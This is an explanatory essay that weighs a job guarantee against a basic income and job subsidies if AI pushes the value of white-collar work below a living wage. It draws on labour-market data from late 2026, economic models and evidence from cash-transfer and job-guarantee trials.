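# Job guarantee or basic income when white-collar work no longer pays, and whether a job subsidy can grow into a guarantee

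## What a job guarantee, a basic income and a job subsidy are, and what it means for white-collar work to stop paying

A job guarantee, a universal basic income and a job subsidy are three ways for a government to support people whose work does not earn them a living. A universal basic income, or basic income, is a regular cash payment to every adult or resident, with no work requirement or means test. A job guarantee is an entitlement, in law or under a programme's rules, to a publicly funded job at a set wage for anyone eligible who asks for one. A job subsidy is public money given to an employer, directly or through the tax system, for employing someone. Economists have debated all three for decades, mostly as responses to slumps and poverty. Because of artificial intelligence, office and professional workers, who have seldom needed such support, might also become unable to find an employer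 who will pay them enough to live on.

### Four questions that separate the policies

| | Basic income | Job guarantee | Job subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the claim? | Every adult or resident | Anyone eligible who wants work | The employer |
| What does the claimant owe in return? | Nothing | Hours of work | A hire, or a worker kept on |
| Who chooses the task? | Nobody | The public body or nonprofit that runs the project | The employer |
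| Who sets the amount? | The government | The government, as a wage | The government sets the subsidy; employer and worker settle the wage |

The three policies differ mainly in who can claim them. A person whom every firm turns away still receives a basic income and can ask for a guaranteed job, but gets nothing from a job subsidy.

*The Job Guarantee* (Tcherneva, 2018) sets out a detailed plan for a job guarantee in the United States. The federal government would pay, and local governments, nonprofits and cooperatives would run the projects. Workers would earn $15 an hour plus benefits. Taking part would be voluntary. Someone who loses a job could draw unemployment insurance first and ask for a guaranteed job when it runs out. Unlike workfare, the plan would not make anyone work for benefits they already receive. The wage would also set a floor for the whole economy, since few people would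 stay in a worse job than the one the government offers.

A basic income is simpler because it pays everyone the same amount. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* criticizes it for spending whatever AI raises on equal payments to people "regardless of need". Job subsidies take many forms, and some go to the worker while others go to the employer. Oren Cass, for instance, wants to replace parts of traditional welfare with a wage subsidy added to the worker's paycheck, as Harvard's Ash Center reports. Where wages can adjust freely, paying the worker or the employer should have much the same effect, but a minimum wage makes the results differ. A firm that gains less from a worker than the minimum wage will not hire her if the subsidy goes to her, however large it is, but it might if the subsidy goes to the firm.

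A marginal job subsidy is narrower still, covering either only hires that add to an employer's workforce or only a small group of people at the edge of employment. *Betting on Humans* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) proposes one such subsidy, the junior job subsidy, for people starting a first job or entering a new industry.

An invented household can illustrate what each policy would pay. It consists of an accountant who earned $80,000 a year until her firm let her go, her husband, who earns $30,000, and one child. Under a basic income of $1,000 a month per adult (a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple), the household receives $24,000 a year. Half of that goes to the husband, who has lost no income. If the accountant later finds bookkeeping work at $28,000, she keeps her basic income as well as her wages.

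Under Tcherneva's guarantee, a worker can claim a job at $15 an hour, or $31,200 a year plus benefits for working 40 hours a week, year-round. She is paid only if she works, and the town or a local nonprofit chooses her work, such as school budgets or debt counselling.

A job subsidy of $10,000 a year goes to the employer, not directly to the household. A firm that gains $28,000 a year from her work could then pay her up to $38,000 and break even. How much of the $10,000 reaches her depends on how hard other firms compete to hire her. All three policies would leave her far below her old salary.

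Each design also draws criticism. Deadweight is subsidy spent on hires that firms would have made anyway. Crowding out happens when subsidised or guaranteed jobs replace ordinary ones, so that total employment rises by less than the number of people in the programme. Critics of guarantees worry about make-work, or tasks set only to keep someone employed, whose results nobody would miss. Critics of basic income object that it doesn't provide the non-wage benefits of work, meaning the structure, contact, status and sense of being useful that a job gives.

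All three ideas long predate today's computers. In 1797 Thomas Paine proposed giving everyone a lump sum at 21, funded by a tax on inheritances, and his contemporary Thomas Spence wanted parishes to share out land rents equally every quarter. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs helped revive basic income in the 1980s. In 1936 Nicholas Kaldor, a Hungarian-born British economist, argued for wage subsidies as a remedy for unemployment. Edmund Phelps argued in *Rewarding Work* (1997) for a lasting subsidy to employers of low-wage workers. From the 1960s the American economist Hyman Minsky wanted the government to be the "employer of last resort", offering a job to anyone the private sector did not want. The programme would grow in slumps and shrink in booms, as it would under Tcherneva's blueprint.

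### Three things "stops paying" could mean

What a firm will pay a worker depends on the market value of her output, which is what the firm gains by employing one more person, before paying the wage. Economists call this the marginal product. AI can lower it by doing the same work for less. If software prepares a tax return to the same standard for two dollars, a human preparer's return is also worth about two dollars to the firm, however long she trained. AI can also raise the marginal product by letting the same person serve five times as many clients, if there are enough clients.

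In the mildest version of the scenario, people lose their jobs but could still earn more than they need to live on in other jobs. They have to find those jobs, and perhaps retrain for them. In the meantime they need temporary support: unemployment insurance, help with the job search, and maybe a subsidy for firms that hire while jobs are hard to find.

A lasting fall in pay is a different problem. The accountant finds work, but at $50,000, and never earns $80,000 again. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) gives the example of hand-weaving in the Industrial Revolution, where wages and employment both fell sharply once the mechanised loom spread. Tawil, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, recommends that governments design and pilot wage insurance and applied training now. Wage insurance pays a displaced worker part of the gap between the old wage and the new one. It suits someone who has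 taken a worse job and can live on it, but it usually ends after a few years, even if the pay cut is permanent.

The case for a job guarantee or a basic income is strongest in a more extreme version, in which the market value of most office work falls below a living wage, the pay on which a full-time worker can get by. If *v* is the market value of a year's work, *L* is the living wage and *s* is the subsidy, a firm will offer a job at the living wage only if *v* + *s* is at least *L*. The smallest subsidy that works is therefore *L* − *v*. If *L* is $31,200, the pay of the guaranteed job, and the accountant's work is worth $28,000, a subsidy of $3,200 is enough. If the value of her work falls to $8,000, the subsidy has to be $23,200, about three quarters of her wage. If it falls to zero, the government pays her whole wage. This arithmetic is the basis for the idea of escalation, which means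 raising and widening a job subsidy until it works as a job guarantee.

Temporary support and wage insurance help little when white-collar work no longer pays. Retraining for another desk job leads to another job that does not pay, and temporary payments end too soon. The remaining option is a continuing transfer, either as cash or as pay for work. A job guarantee can operate in these conditions because, in Tcherneva's design, the jobs it offers do not have to turn a profit. Tutoring a struggling child, for example, may be worth a great deal to the town even if no customer will pay for it.

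There will probably always be work for people because, as some economists argue, they will always have a comparative advantage in something. But that doesn't guarantee that the work will pay enough to cover the rent. Tawil expects AI to disrupt physical and social work less, but doubts that people who lose office jobs will be well placed to move into that work.

The world could still be rich in the extreme version. The AI company Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI becomes a general substitute for human labour while the economy grows on a scale unprecedented in modern times. The hard part would then be getting income to people who can no longer earn it.

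Forecasters disagree about how likely this is, and Tawil sorts them into three camps. The "alarmed", among them Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labour within roughly a decade. Amodei has said it could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. The "patient", such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect the same forces to take several decades, because AI systems are brittle and firms change slowly. The "excited", such as the investor Marc Andreessen, expect AI to create more work than it eliminates. The camps disagree about how fast AI will become reliable and spread through firms, and about how strongly cheaper cognitive work will create demand for people elsewhere. The alarmed have considerable evidence that AI is quickly becoming more reliable. On GDPval, an OpenAI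 test built from tasks in 44 occupations, expert judges rated the work of a model released in March 2026 as good as or better than a professional's 83 percent of the time.

Even those who are alarmed mostly forecast lost jobs, though, which falls short of the extreme version, because a person who loses a job to software can still be worth a living wage to another employer. All three versions could begin with firms hiring fewer people, so a government may struggle to tell them apart. It might let benefits run out during a lasting collapse, when people have no other work to go to, or build a permanent programme for a temporary slump. Some proposals therefore rely on a trigger, which starts or enlarges a programme without a new vote when a published statistic crosses a threshold. For this to work, governments must be able to use the statistic to distinguish between the versions.

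### The labour market at the end of 2026

The extreme version is a contingency, and nothing in the American data at the end of 2026 looks like it. Unemployment was 4 percent in November, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), down from the 4.4 percent that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported for December 2025. The Bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026) reported that in October, unemployment was 2.6 percent among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, and average hourly pay was 3.1 percent higher than a year earlier. Professional and business services, which includes much office work, had added 269,000 jobs since a low in October 2025.

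Hiring is weaker than those figures suggest. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and revisions lowered the September and October figures by a combined 78,000, as PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported. The November drop means little by itself, because the Bureau counts a monthly change as statistically significant only from about 122,000. But over the 12 months before October, the average monthly gain was just 48,000. CBS News linked the November figure to high interest rates and inflation.

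The unemployment rate would also be a poor indicator that white-collar work had stopped paying, because the official survey counts anyone who did any paid work during the reference week as employed. An accountant who now delivers parcels ten hours a week would count as employed. In October, 4.8 million people were working part time because they could not get full-time hours, 339,000 more than in September.

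The clearest sign of trouble is among people starting white-collar careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August update of a Stanford study first published a year earlier, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They found no economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose about 6 percent across their sample and about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations (the top two fifths) and grew about 10 percent in the rest. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations is now 19 percent below where it would be had it kept pace with the rest, up from a gap of 15 percent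 in July 2025.

Two details help show which version of the scenario this might be an early sign of: firms are hiring fewer young people into these jobs rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay has not adjusted. If the market value of junior office work is falling, firms have so far responded by hiring fewer people, and those they hire earn about what they would have earned anyway.

Research at the Census Bureau has found similar effects. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used government records that match workers to employers. It found that hires of 22- to 24-year-olds dropped right after ChatGPT's release in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, and that their employment there fell 12 percent over ten quarters. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) scored college majors by how exposed their recent graduates' usual jobs are, then tracked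 graduates' employment and earnings before and after late 2022. For the most exposed tenth of majors, the chance of initial employment fell by five percentage points and initial earnings by 13 percent, according to *The Solution to the AI Catch-22* (Sperling and Waldman, 2026), which quotes the study's comparison with graduating into a large recession. That comparison is worrying because people who start work in a recession earn less for at least 10 to 15 years.

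A 13 percent drop in starting earnings seems inconsistent with the Stanford finding on base pay. The results most likely differ because the two studies measure different people. A computer science graduate who ends up working in a shop lowers the average earnings for her major but doesn't affect software salaries.

Whether AI is the cause is a separate question, and still disputed. In *The Broken Ladder*, first circulated in May, Lambert and Schindler (2026) say they think remote work explains much of the fall in juniors' share of new hires. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the jobs people can do from home; across occupations, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77. Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms gain less from training them. Lambert and Schindler used data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the United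 States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Taken alone, high exposure to either AI or remote work predicts a fall of around five percentage points in the share of new hires going to juniors. When they include both in the same model, the remote-work effect remains, while the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero. They limit this claim to the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, and do not rule out strong effects of AI on work.

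The Stanford update tests this objection with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. The gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least AI-exposed fifths of occupations is 17.9 percentage points before adjustment and 15.2 after adjusting for remote work, so remote work explains little of the gap in those data. Education explains much more. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap to 9.1 points, and adjusting for education, remote work and interest rates together leaves 8.0, with a margin of error from roughly a 19-point shortfall to a 3-point gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs, or that AI may replace textbook knowledge in particular, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect they are looking for.

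Interest rates are the other possible cause. Job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, according to research reviewed in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, and that timing fits the Federal Reserve's rate rises better. Tucker estimates that rate shocks may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment. But rate rises do not easily explain why the Stanford gap kept widening into mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* doubts that exposure to AI is driving the weak market for young graduates.

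Private payrolls and government records both show the hiring gap, so it is hard to dismiss. AI could account for most of it or rather little, and the answer affects how long any help should last. Lambert and Schindler are optimistic about their result because managers can learn to train beginners remotely, and they say more dramatic remedies would be needed if AI were the main driver. A subsidy for junior hires could help in both cases, since it makes beginners cheaper to employ. If remote work is the cause, the subsidy can end once firms have learned to manage it. If AI is the cause and keeps improving, the subsidy needed to get a beginner hired grows every year.

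## Deciding whether to attach work to the payment

Once a subsidy covers most of a worker's wage, the government could instead send her the money and let her keep her time. A full-time job takes about 2,080 hours a year, so if the accountant's work is worth only $8,000 a year, she produces less than $4 for every hour she gives up. On those figures alone, cash looks better, so the case for a job has to rest on benefits that the market value of her output doesn't include.

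### What a job might add

Gene Sperling has recently argued for attaching work. He was a top economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, and in January he started an Economic Dignity Lab at Georgetown University (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) says full employment should be the goal even if AI destroys jobs on a large scale. He objects to plans that would give every American an equal share of AI's gains in cash or company stock. He gives four independent reasons: these plans undervalue what work gives people besides pay, give up the upward pressure that full employment puts on wages, spend money that could create jobs, and overlook how much useful work needs doing.

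Sperling cites Franklin Roosevelt on the benefits of work beyond wages. In the 1930s Roosevelt's aides told him that writing cheques to the unemployed could cost much less than housing, feeding and supervising them on public works. He chose public works anyway, to preserve people's self-respect. He also thought taxpayers would keep supporting relief if recipients did their part, which Sperling calls a "compact of contribution". As modern evidence, Sperling notes that the long-term unemployed have worse health, more divorces and higher mortality.

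The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered this kind of argument in *Basic Income, Not Basic Jobs* (2018), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He points out that unemployed people are also short of money and under constant pressure to find work, and that their friends are busy all day, so their unhappiness doesn't prove that people need jobs. Retired people seem to do fine, and anyone on a basic income who wants a job can still take one. Making the payment depend on work is justified only if one believes that people need work, don't realise it, and will find out only if somebody makes them do it, a belief Alexander dismisses.

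But he assumes that jobs will be available, and even expects more openings because people who hate working will have quit. When white-collar work no longer pays, an accountant who would love to keep working may find nobody who will hire her at a wage that covers her train fare. The non-wage benefits of work are then a reason to offer her a job, which is much easier to defend than requiring her to take one.

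Sperling's claim about useful work is easier to check. His earlier essay for Democracy Journal proposes using AI's gains to fund millions of "double dignity jobs", decent jobs in which people help others to live decently. The United States has about 1.5 million skilled support workers for between 8 and 16 million people with disabilities such as autism, Down syndrome or cerebral palsy. Eight million pupils attend schools without a counsellor.

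These shortages are a good reason to hire support workers and counsellors, but a weaker reason to give those jobs to anyone who needs one. A town could recruit the best counsellors it can find and send everyone else a cheque, which is roughly what Alexander recommends for public works. He thinks guaranteed workers could easily do more harm than good. In his example, a $10,000 payment buys $8,000 worth of labour in a soup kitchen, so the programme seems to cost only $2,000, but then a worker leaves the stove on and burns the building down. However, he was writing about people whom ordinary employers won't keep. Most redundant accountants have held down jobs for years and probably wouldn't cause such accidents, but it is less clear whether they would be good at looking after someone with dementia.

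A job guarantee could also affect other workers' pay. Sperling expects full employment to give workers more power and a larger share of what AI adds to productivity. Tcherneva (2026), in *After the Wreckage*, goes further. She used to present the job guarantee mainly as Minsky did, as a way to steady employment, and wanted to keep it as small as possible. She now wants it to be a permanent labour standard that sets minimum terms for hours and working conditions as well as pay. If an Uber driver can get a public job in community transport with regular hours and full benefits, every firm that relies on drivers has to improve its offer. Tcherneva compares this to public schools and libraries, which guarantee access and also compete with private providers. She no longer thinks guaranteed jobs need to be clearly separated from the ordinary public sector, and wants the programme to help staff clinics,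 nursing homes and childcare centres.

Cash can do some of this as well. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) shows in a simple model that if people keep a transfer whether or not they work, they choose to work less, labour becomes scarcer and the market wage rises. *Welfare for the 21st century* (Kasy and Lehner, 2026) argues that an income to fall back on also strengthens a worker's bargaining position, because she can refuse bad terms and her employer knows this even if she never leaves. If she would lose her benefits along with her job, as with the Earned Income Tax Credit in the United States, it is harder for her to complain.

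Both policies therefore give workers more bargaining power. Tcherneva's probably does more for low-paid workers, because a job at $31,200 a year is a much better alternative than $12,000 in cash. But neither policy can raise private wages far in the extreme version of the scenario, where cheap machines cap what firms will pay people. For example, a firm will buy a self-driving car if it can make deliveries for less than it costs to employ a driver at the new labour standard.

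Sperling's remaining claim is that a basic income would leave the government little money for creating jobs. In Democracy Journal, he estimates that the basic income Andrew Yang proposed when running for president would cost over $3 trillion a year, and a more recent plan by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about $3.6 trillion. Creating 20 million jobs at $75,000 each would cost another $1.5 trillion. These are gross figures, however. If progressive income taxes fund a basic income, as Kasy and Lehner observe, only people with low market incomes gain on balance, since the others pay at least as much in extra tax as they receive. The net transfer is then much less than $3 trillion. Sperling still has a point about the politics, because voters who have just accepted one enormous tax rise may refuse a second one for jobs.

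### When it would be best to stop working

Korinek and Juelfs ask how a well-meaning planner would share out work and income if she could start from scratch and knew what everyone was capable of. Take one person first. She has some income from sources other than work, such as investments or a benefit, and a year of her full-time work would produce *v* dollars. If the two together don't cover subsistence, she dies. If the other income doesn't cover subsistence by itself, she has to work. Once it does, she should work only if

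*v* > *h* / *d*

where *h* is the value to her of the first bit of leisure she would give up, and *d* is the value to her of one more dollar. The richer she is, the less an extra dollar matters, so *d* falls and the threshold *h* / *d* rises. She can therefore reach the point of stopping in two ways, because her work has lost its value or because she has become better off without it.

Suppose the threshold is always half of what the accountant has beyond subsistence. If she has $20,000 beyond subsistence, the threshold is $10,000, so she should keep working while her work is worth $28,000 but stop once it is worth $8,000. If AI makes the country so rich that she has $60,000 beyond subsistence, the threshold is $30,000, and she should stop even if her work is still worth $28,000.

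A planner who weighs everyone's welfare equally gives everyone the same income and assigns more work to those who produce more. As the economy grows richer, she lets the least productive stop working first, because they value leisure as much as anyone else and the economy loses least when they stop. If machines produce enough, nobody works. Until then, more productive people are worse off than less productive people because they have the same income and less free time. This is close to the reverse of a welfare system that pushes people with low earning power into jobs. No government could copy it exactly, since capable people would have an incentive to hide how much they can produce.

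In the model, some people enjoy their work so much that they should keep doing it even when it produces nothing of value. This doesn't justify a subsidy, because they will take their own enjoyment into account when deciding whether to work. With a basic income to live on, they can work for very little or for nothing. Korinek and Juelfs suspect that most workers are different. Someone who values a job only for its pay would give it up for less than her full wage, because she would also get her time back. They cite a Gallup report that nearly 85 percent of employees worldwide, and 65 percent in the United States, are not engaged in their work. That is fairly weak support, since people who are not engaged in their work may still rely on the routine it gives them.

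A subsidy makes sense when a worker's own choice leaves something out. She may ignore what her work does for other people, such as the colleagues who would miss her company, or the political stability that comes from having an economy with satisfactory jobs. She may also misjudge her own interests. Korinek and Juelfs give the example of a person who lets his days go by in loneliness and would be happier with a regular schedule and people to talk to. Their formula for the right subsidy is, in simplified notation,

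*s* = (*e* + *m*) / *d*

where *e* is the benefit to others of a little more work and *m* is the part of her own benefit that she overlooks. Either can be negative. Commuters clog the roads, people who work hard for status lower the status of others, and some workaholics would be happier at home with their families, in which case the formula can call for a tax. And because *d* falls as people get richer, a spillover of the same size justifies more dollars of subsidy in a rich economy than in a poor one.

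In the model, each person chooses how much to work at whatever her work is worth, on the assumption that someone will always be there to organise the job. But a person can't easily provide herself with colleagues, or with deadlines that anyone else cares about. If her output is worth less than the cost of a desk and a manager, no firm will supply them, however much she would enjoy the job. The government may therefore have to pay for the workplace even if people would turn up without a subsidy. Korinek and Juelfs accept something close to this for the transition, when they think supporting jobs for those who want them may be desirable.

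Korinek and Juelfs guess that in the long run, society would do better to find other sources of the benefits people now get from work, such as company and a sense of purpose, and pay everyone a basic income without asking for work. Their main evidence is that people on average become happier when they retire, even though unemployment fills working-age adults with dread. They attribute this partly to the common belief that retired people have earned their rest, and partly to the customs and institutions that support them. They would like policymakers to say that humanity as a whole has finished its economic mission and can now retire, and to build institutions that provide company and purpose. They allow that this could take a generation. The comparison may make life without work look better than it would be, because retired people often have friends who have retired too and, unlike a 24-year-old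 who has never been hired, have a career to look back on.

### Work as a test of need

Another argument for requiring work doesn't depend on work being good for anybody. The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate made it in their 1992 paper *Workfare versus Welfare*. People know what they could earn, but the government often doesn't, so if it offers cash, people who could support themselves may claim it too. Requiring hours of work in return keeps away people with well-paid jobs, because they can earn more in that time.

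A simplified example shows how a work requirement can save money. Suppose that poor people can earn $10 an hour and need another $12,000 a year, that everyone else can earn $40 an hour, and that the government can't tell them apart. If it offers $12,000 in cash, everyone claims it. Now suppose it offers $16,000 but requires 400 hours of work. A poor person gives up $4,000 of other earnings, so she gains the $12,000 she needs. Someone who earns $40 an hour would have to give up $16,000 to get $16,000, so she has no reason to apply. The government pays a third more per claimant but pays only the poor, so this is cheaper than cash for everyone as long as the poor make up less than three quarters of the population. In general, their share has to be below 1 minus the ratio of the low wage to the high one.

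The 400 hours of work screen out people who don't need help even if the work is worthless, but every poor person then spends ten full-time weeks proving that she is poor. Besley and Coate leave this lost time out of their analysis because they assume a government that wants only to bring everyone up to a minimum income as cheaply as possible. Kasy and Lehner object that, if people are the best judges of their own welfare, attaching work to a payment can only make recipients worse off, since they could have chosen to work anyway. That is right for a payment of a given size, but a defender of screening can answer that turning away people who don't need help allows a larger payment for those who do.

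Screening works because the two groups differ in what they could earn elsewhere, and a collapse in white-collar pay would close much of that gap. If the $40 worker can now earn only $15, the government has to demand 2,400 hours of work to keep her away, which is more than a full-time year. Even then, the requirement would save money only if the poor made up less than a third of the population. At that pay, she may well need the help herself. Besley and Coate also suggest that a work requirement can encourage people to invest in skills so that they never need the programme, but this does little good if those skills no longer pay.

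Korinek and Juelfs similarly conclude that targeting in general gains a government little once the vast majority of people need support. They add that income from capital is much harder to ascertain than wages. A work requirement might therefore still have some use in deterring claims from people who live comfortably on investments and don't want a public job, though taxing the investments seems more direct.

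### The case for cash

Van Parijs defends basic income on grounds of freedom, and his case doesn't depend on machines replacing workers. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), he argues that to be free, people need the means to do what they might want to do, as well as the legal right. He concludes that a just society should pay everyone the highest basic income it can sustain, including people who would rather surf than work. An obvious objection is that those who work would be supporting those who choose not to. Part of his reply is that good jobs are scarce assets. When there aren't enough jobs to go round, the people who have them earn more than it would take to fill the posts, and he thinks everyone else has a claim to a share of that premium, much as they have to a share of inherited wealth. This reply gets stronger if AI leaves only a few well-paid office jobs and many people who want them.

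The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster thought most workers would see basic income as a way for the lazy to exploit the industrious, and that they would be right. But in a 1988 essay on the right to work, he also doubted that a job created as a right could give anyone self-respect. People can take pride in their work when somebody wants what they produce, but a worker who knows the state created her job to make her feel useful has little reason to feel that way.

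This objection is strong against make-work but much weaker against a job that would be worth doing anyway, since the parents of a disabled child don't much care why the government is paying for a support worker. But a guarantee has to take every applicant, even when the useful jobs are full, so it could easily end up creating the kind of work Elster had in mind.

Alexander's objections are more practical, and many of them come from his experience with patients. If the government supports people through jobs, someone has to decide who is too ill to work, and he thinks the present disability system shows how badly that can go. One of his patients had recovered enough to work about ten hours a week, but when he learned that he would lose his disability payments, he turned the job down and didn't work at all. Deciding who counts as a carer would be harder still. Nursing a dying mother plainly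 matters, but it is less clear whether visiting a sick second cousin for an hour a day should count. Sperling wants to widen the definition of work to include extensive care, and to compensate people for it. That would help in the mother's case, but an official would still have to rule on the cousin's, which wouldn't be necessary under a basic income.

A job guarantee could also leave people stuck with bad bosses. People in ordinary jobs can try to leave, but someone who can't get any other job may have to put up with whatever the guaranteed one is like. Alexander expects governments to take advantage of this when money is tight, because people notice at once if their cheque doesn't arrive, while working conditions can get worse gradually. Managers would also have trouble with people who don't do the work. If managers can fire them, the job is no longer guaranteed, and if they can't, the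 other workers have to do it for them.

These objections are strongest when a guaranteed job is the only support available. Alexander accepts that basic jobs may be better than nothing, but opposes them as an alternative to basic income. Tcherneva's 2018 plan is voluntary, but a person who has run out of savings and unemployment insurance has little choice. An Econlib writer who replied to Alexander called his essay probably the best single defence of basic income they had read, but still favoured subsidising low wages.

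Cash doesn't have to mean a basic income, either. The columnist Matt Bruenig often reminds his readers that most Americans don't have a job, because they are children, elderly or looking after someone. Unemployment benefits, free education and guaranteed health care already help support people who aren't working. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, Bruenig (2026) concludes that the solutions to economic insecurity already exist, and that productive technology makes them easier to afford. But unemployment benefits would have to stop expiring and stop requiring a job search.

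Some critics on the left think this debate starts too late. Liu, in *Beyond Redistribution*, accepts that a basic income could reduce inequality and help people who lose their pay, but objects that it compensates them after the event and leaves the same firms owning the technology and deciding what to automate. Those firms may automate more aggressively once they know the state will support the people they displace. Liu would rather give workers a say in those decisions, through unions and employee ownership, and change the rules on data, intellectual property and corporate governance.

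A job guarantee has the same weakness, since the government hires the people whom firms let go and the firms keep the machines. Liu's criticism therefore helps little in deciding whether a payment should come with work, and more in deciding where the money should come from. Altman's plan, for instance, would tax land and companies to build a fund in which every citizen has a stake. But Liu notes that it would pay only about $13,500 a year after ten years, and such small stakes would give people little control over what the companies do.

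### Offering both

Kasy, at Oxford, and Lehner, at Edinburgh, have helped evaluate a job guarantee pilot in Austria and a basic income experiment in Germany, and they think the two policies complement each other. A basic income gives people security and more control over their lives, while a guaranteed job can provide the benefits of work besides wages. The Austrian participants reported large improvements in structure and social contact. Kasy and Lehner expect the long-term unemployed, who often have several problems at once, to gain more from a guaranteed job, and most other people to gain more from cash. They would therefore pay everyone a basic income as a floor and aim the job guarantee at people who lack what work provides.

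Combining a basic income with a job guarantee makes Alexander's objections much weaker. Nobody has to take a guaranteed job in order to eat, so a worker with a bad boss can quit, and a carer can stay at home without an official's permission. Alexander assumed that anyone who wanted a job could find one, and the guarantee makes that true even when firms aren't hiring. The guaranteed job also doesn't have to be full-time. With a basic income of $1,000 a month and a guaranteed job for 20 hours a week at $15 an hour, the accountant would have $27,600 a year. That is $3,600 less than the full-time guaranteed job alone would pay her, for half the hours.

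The combination is open to Sperling's objection about money, since the government has to fund a payment to everyone before it hires anybody. A government that can afford only one of the two at first has to choose which, and Kasy and Lehner's division between the long-term unemployed and everyone else doesn't quite settle that choice for displaced professionals. An accountant who lost her job last month may have savings, contacts and some idea of what to do next, and cash would probably suit her well. After five years of unanswered applications, she may have more in common with the people who took the guaranteed jobs in Austria.

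## Checking the choice against evidence on cash and on public jobs

Governments and charities have tried both policies on a small scale, though never on a large group of displaced professionals. Most of the cash trials test whether people stop working when they receive money without conditions, and the job trials test whether a public job makes unemployed people better off. An experiment among refugees in Bangladesh comes closest to the choice a government would face, because some participants got a job while others got the same money without having to work.

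### Cash in the United States and Germany

From November 2020 to October 2023, two nonprofits paid 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month with no conditions. They were picked by lottery from 3,000 participants, and the other 2,000 got $50 a month as a control group. Everyone was between 21 and 40, with a household income of at most three times the federal poverty line. The average household had three people and an income of $29,900 a year, so the payments raised its income by about 40 percent. At the start, 58 percent of participants had a job and about a fifth had a bachelor's degree.

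*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) combined employers' earnings records with surveys and phone diaries. It found that the payments lowered labour market participation by 4.1 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Excluding the payments, recipients' own income fell by about $1,800 a year. Other adults in the household also worked less, and the household earned 28 cents less for every dollar it received. A household that got $12,000 a year therefore ended up about $8,600 ahead, with more free time.

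Most of that time went on leisure. Recipients didn't spend noticeably more time on childcare, job search or improving their skills. Those who were out of work stayed out for 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months, but their jobs were no better afterwards. This is discouraging for some supporters of basic income, who hope that it will let people hold out for a better job. Vivalt and colleagues asked about working conditions in great detail and could rule out even small improvements, including a wage gain of more than 58 cents. Recipients' wellbeing rose in the first year and then fell back to the level of the control group.

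Younger recipients seem to account for much of the drop in employment. OpenResearch, which led the research, reported in an earlier summary, *Key Findings*, that recipients under 30 were roughly four percentage points less likely to be employed, while those over 30 showed no significant change. This comparison is exploratory, so it is only weak evidence of how a mid-career accountant would respond.

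Other recent American trials paid less in total and mostly found smaller effects on work. Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid $400 a month for under a year, and researchers saw no significant effect on employment. Mothers who received $333 a month in a trial called Baby's First Years did not work less. But the Compton Pledge in California, which paid about $450 a month for two years, moderately reduced recipients' other income.

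The German trial, Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, was more generous but much smaller. Starting in June 2021, it paid 107 people €1,200 a month for three years. Participants were again between 21 and 40, but they all lived alone, had personal incomes between €1,100 and €2,600 a month, and had not been unemployed for more than a year. The researchers sorted candidates into blocks of 32 similar people and drew recipients at random within each block. The remaining 1,580 people formed the comparison group and got only small fees for filling in surveys.

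*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found almost no difference in employment, which fell 0.3 percentage points more among recipients than in the control group. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than they otherwise would have, and about 3 percent moved to part-time jobs. As a result, the state lost roughly €90 a month per recipient in taxes and social contributions, or 7.5 percent of the payment. The study had so few recipients that the changes in hours and revenue could both be due to chance.

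The German results are most striking for wellbeing. According to *Welfare for the 21st century*, recipients reported large improvements in mental health, life satisfaction and sense of purpose, and a substantial share of the gains outlasted the payments. Recipients slept more, saw more of their friends and gave more money away. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues report in *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* that recipients also saved around a third of the money.

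### Why the two trials seem to disagree

The German and American results on work are mostly compatible. Both groups cut their hours by similar amounts. The results differ on whether people left work altogether, but the German estimate has a margin of error of about five points either way, a range that includes the American fall of 4.1 points. The gap between the two estimates is 3.8 points, about one and a half times the German trial's standard error, before allowing for any uncertainty in the American figure. "No effect on employment" is a fair description of what happened to these 107 people, but it is weak evidence that the true effect is zero.

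If the difference is real, it probably comes from the recipients' circumstances when they joined. In the American trial, 42 percent had no job at that point and 32 percent had a disability, according to Pathways to Work, a US government review of evidence. Someone between jobs can respond to a payment by staying out of work longer, while most of the Germans would have had to quit a job. German law also gives many employees a right to shorter hours, so they could work less without quitting. The size of the payment doesn't explain the difference, since it raised the German recipients' household income by 46 to 110 percent and they still left work no more often.

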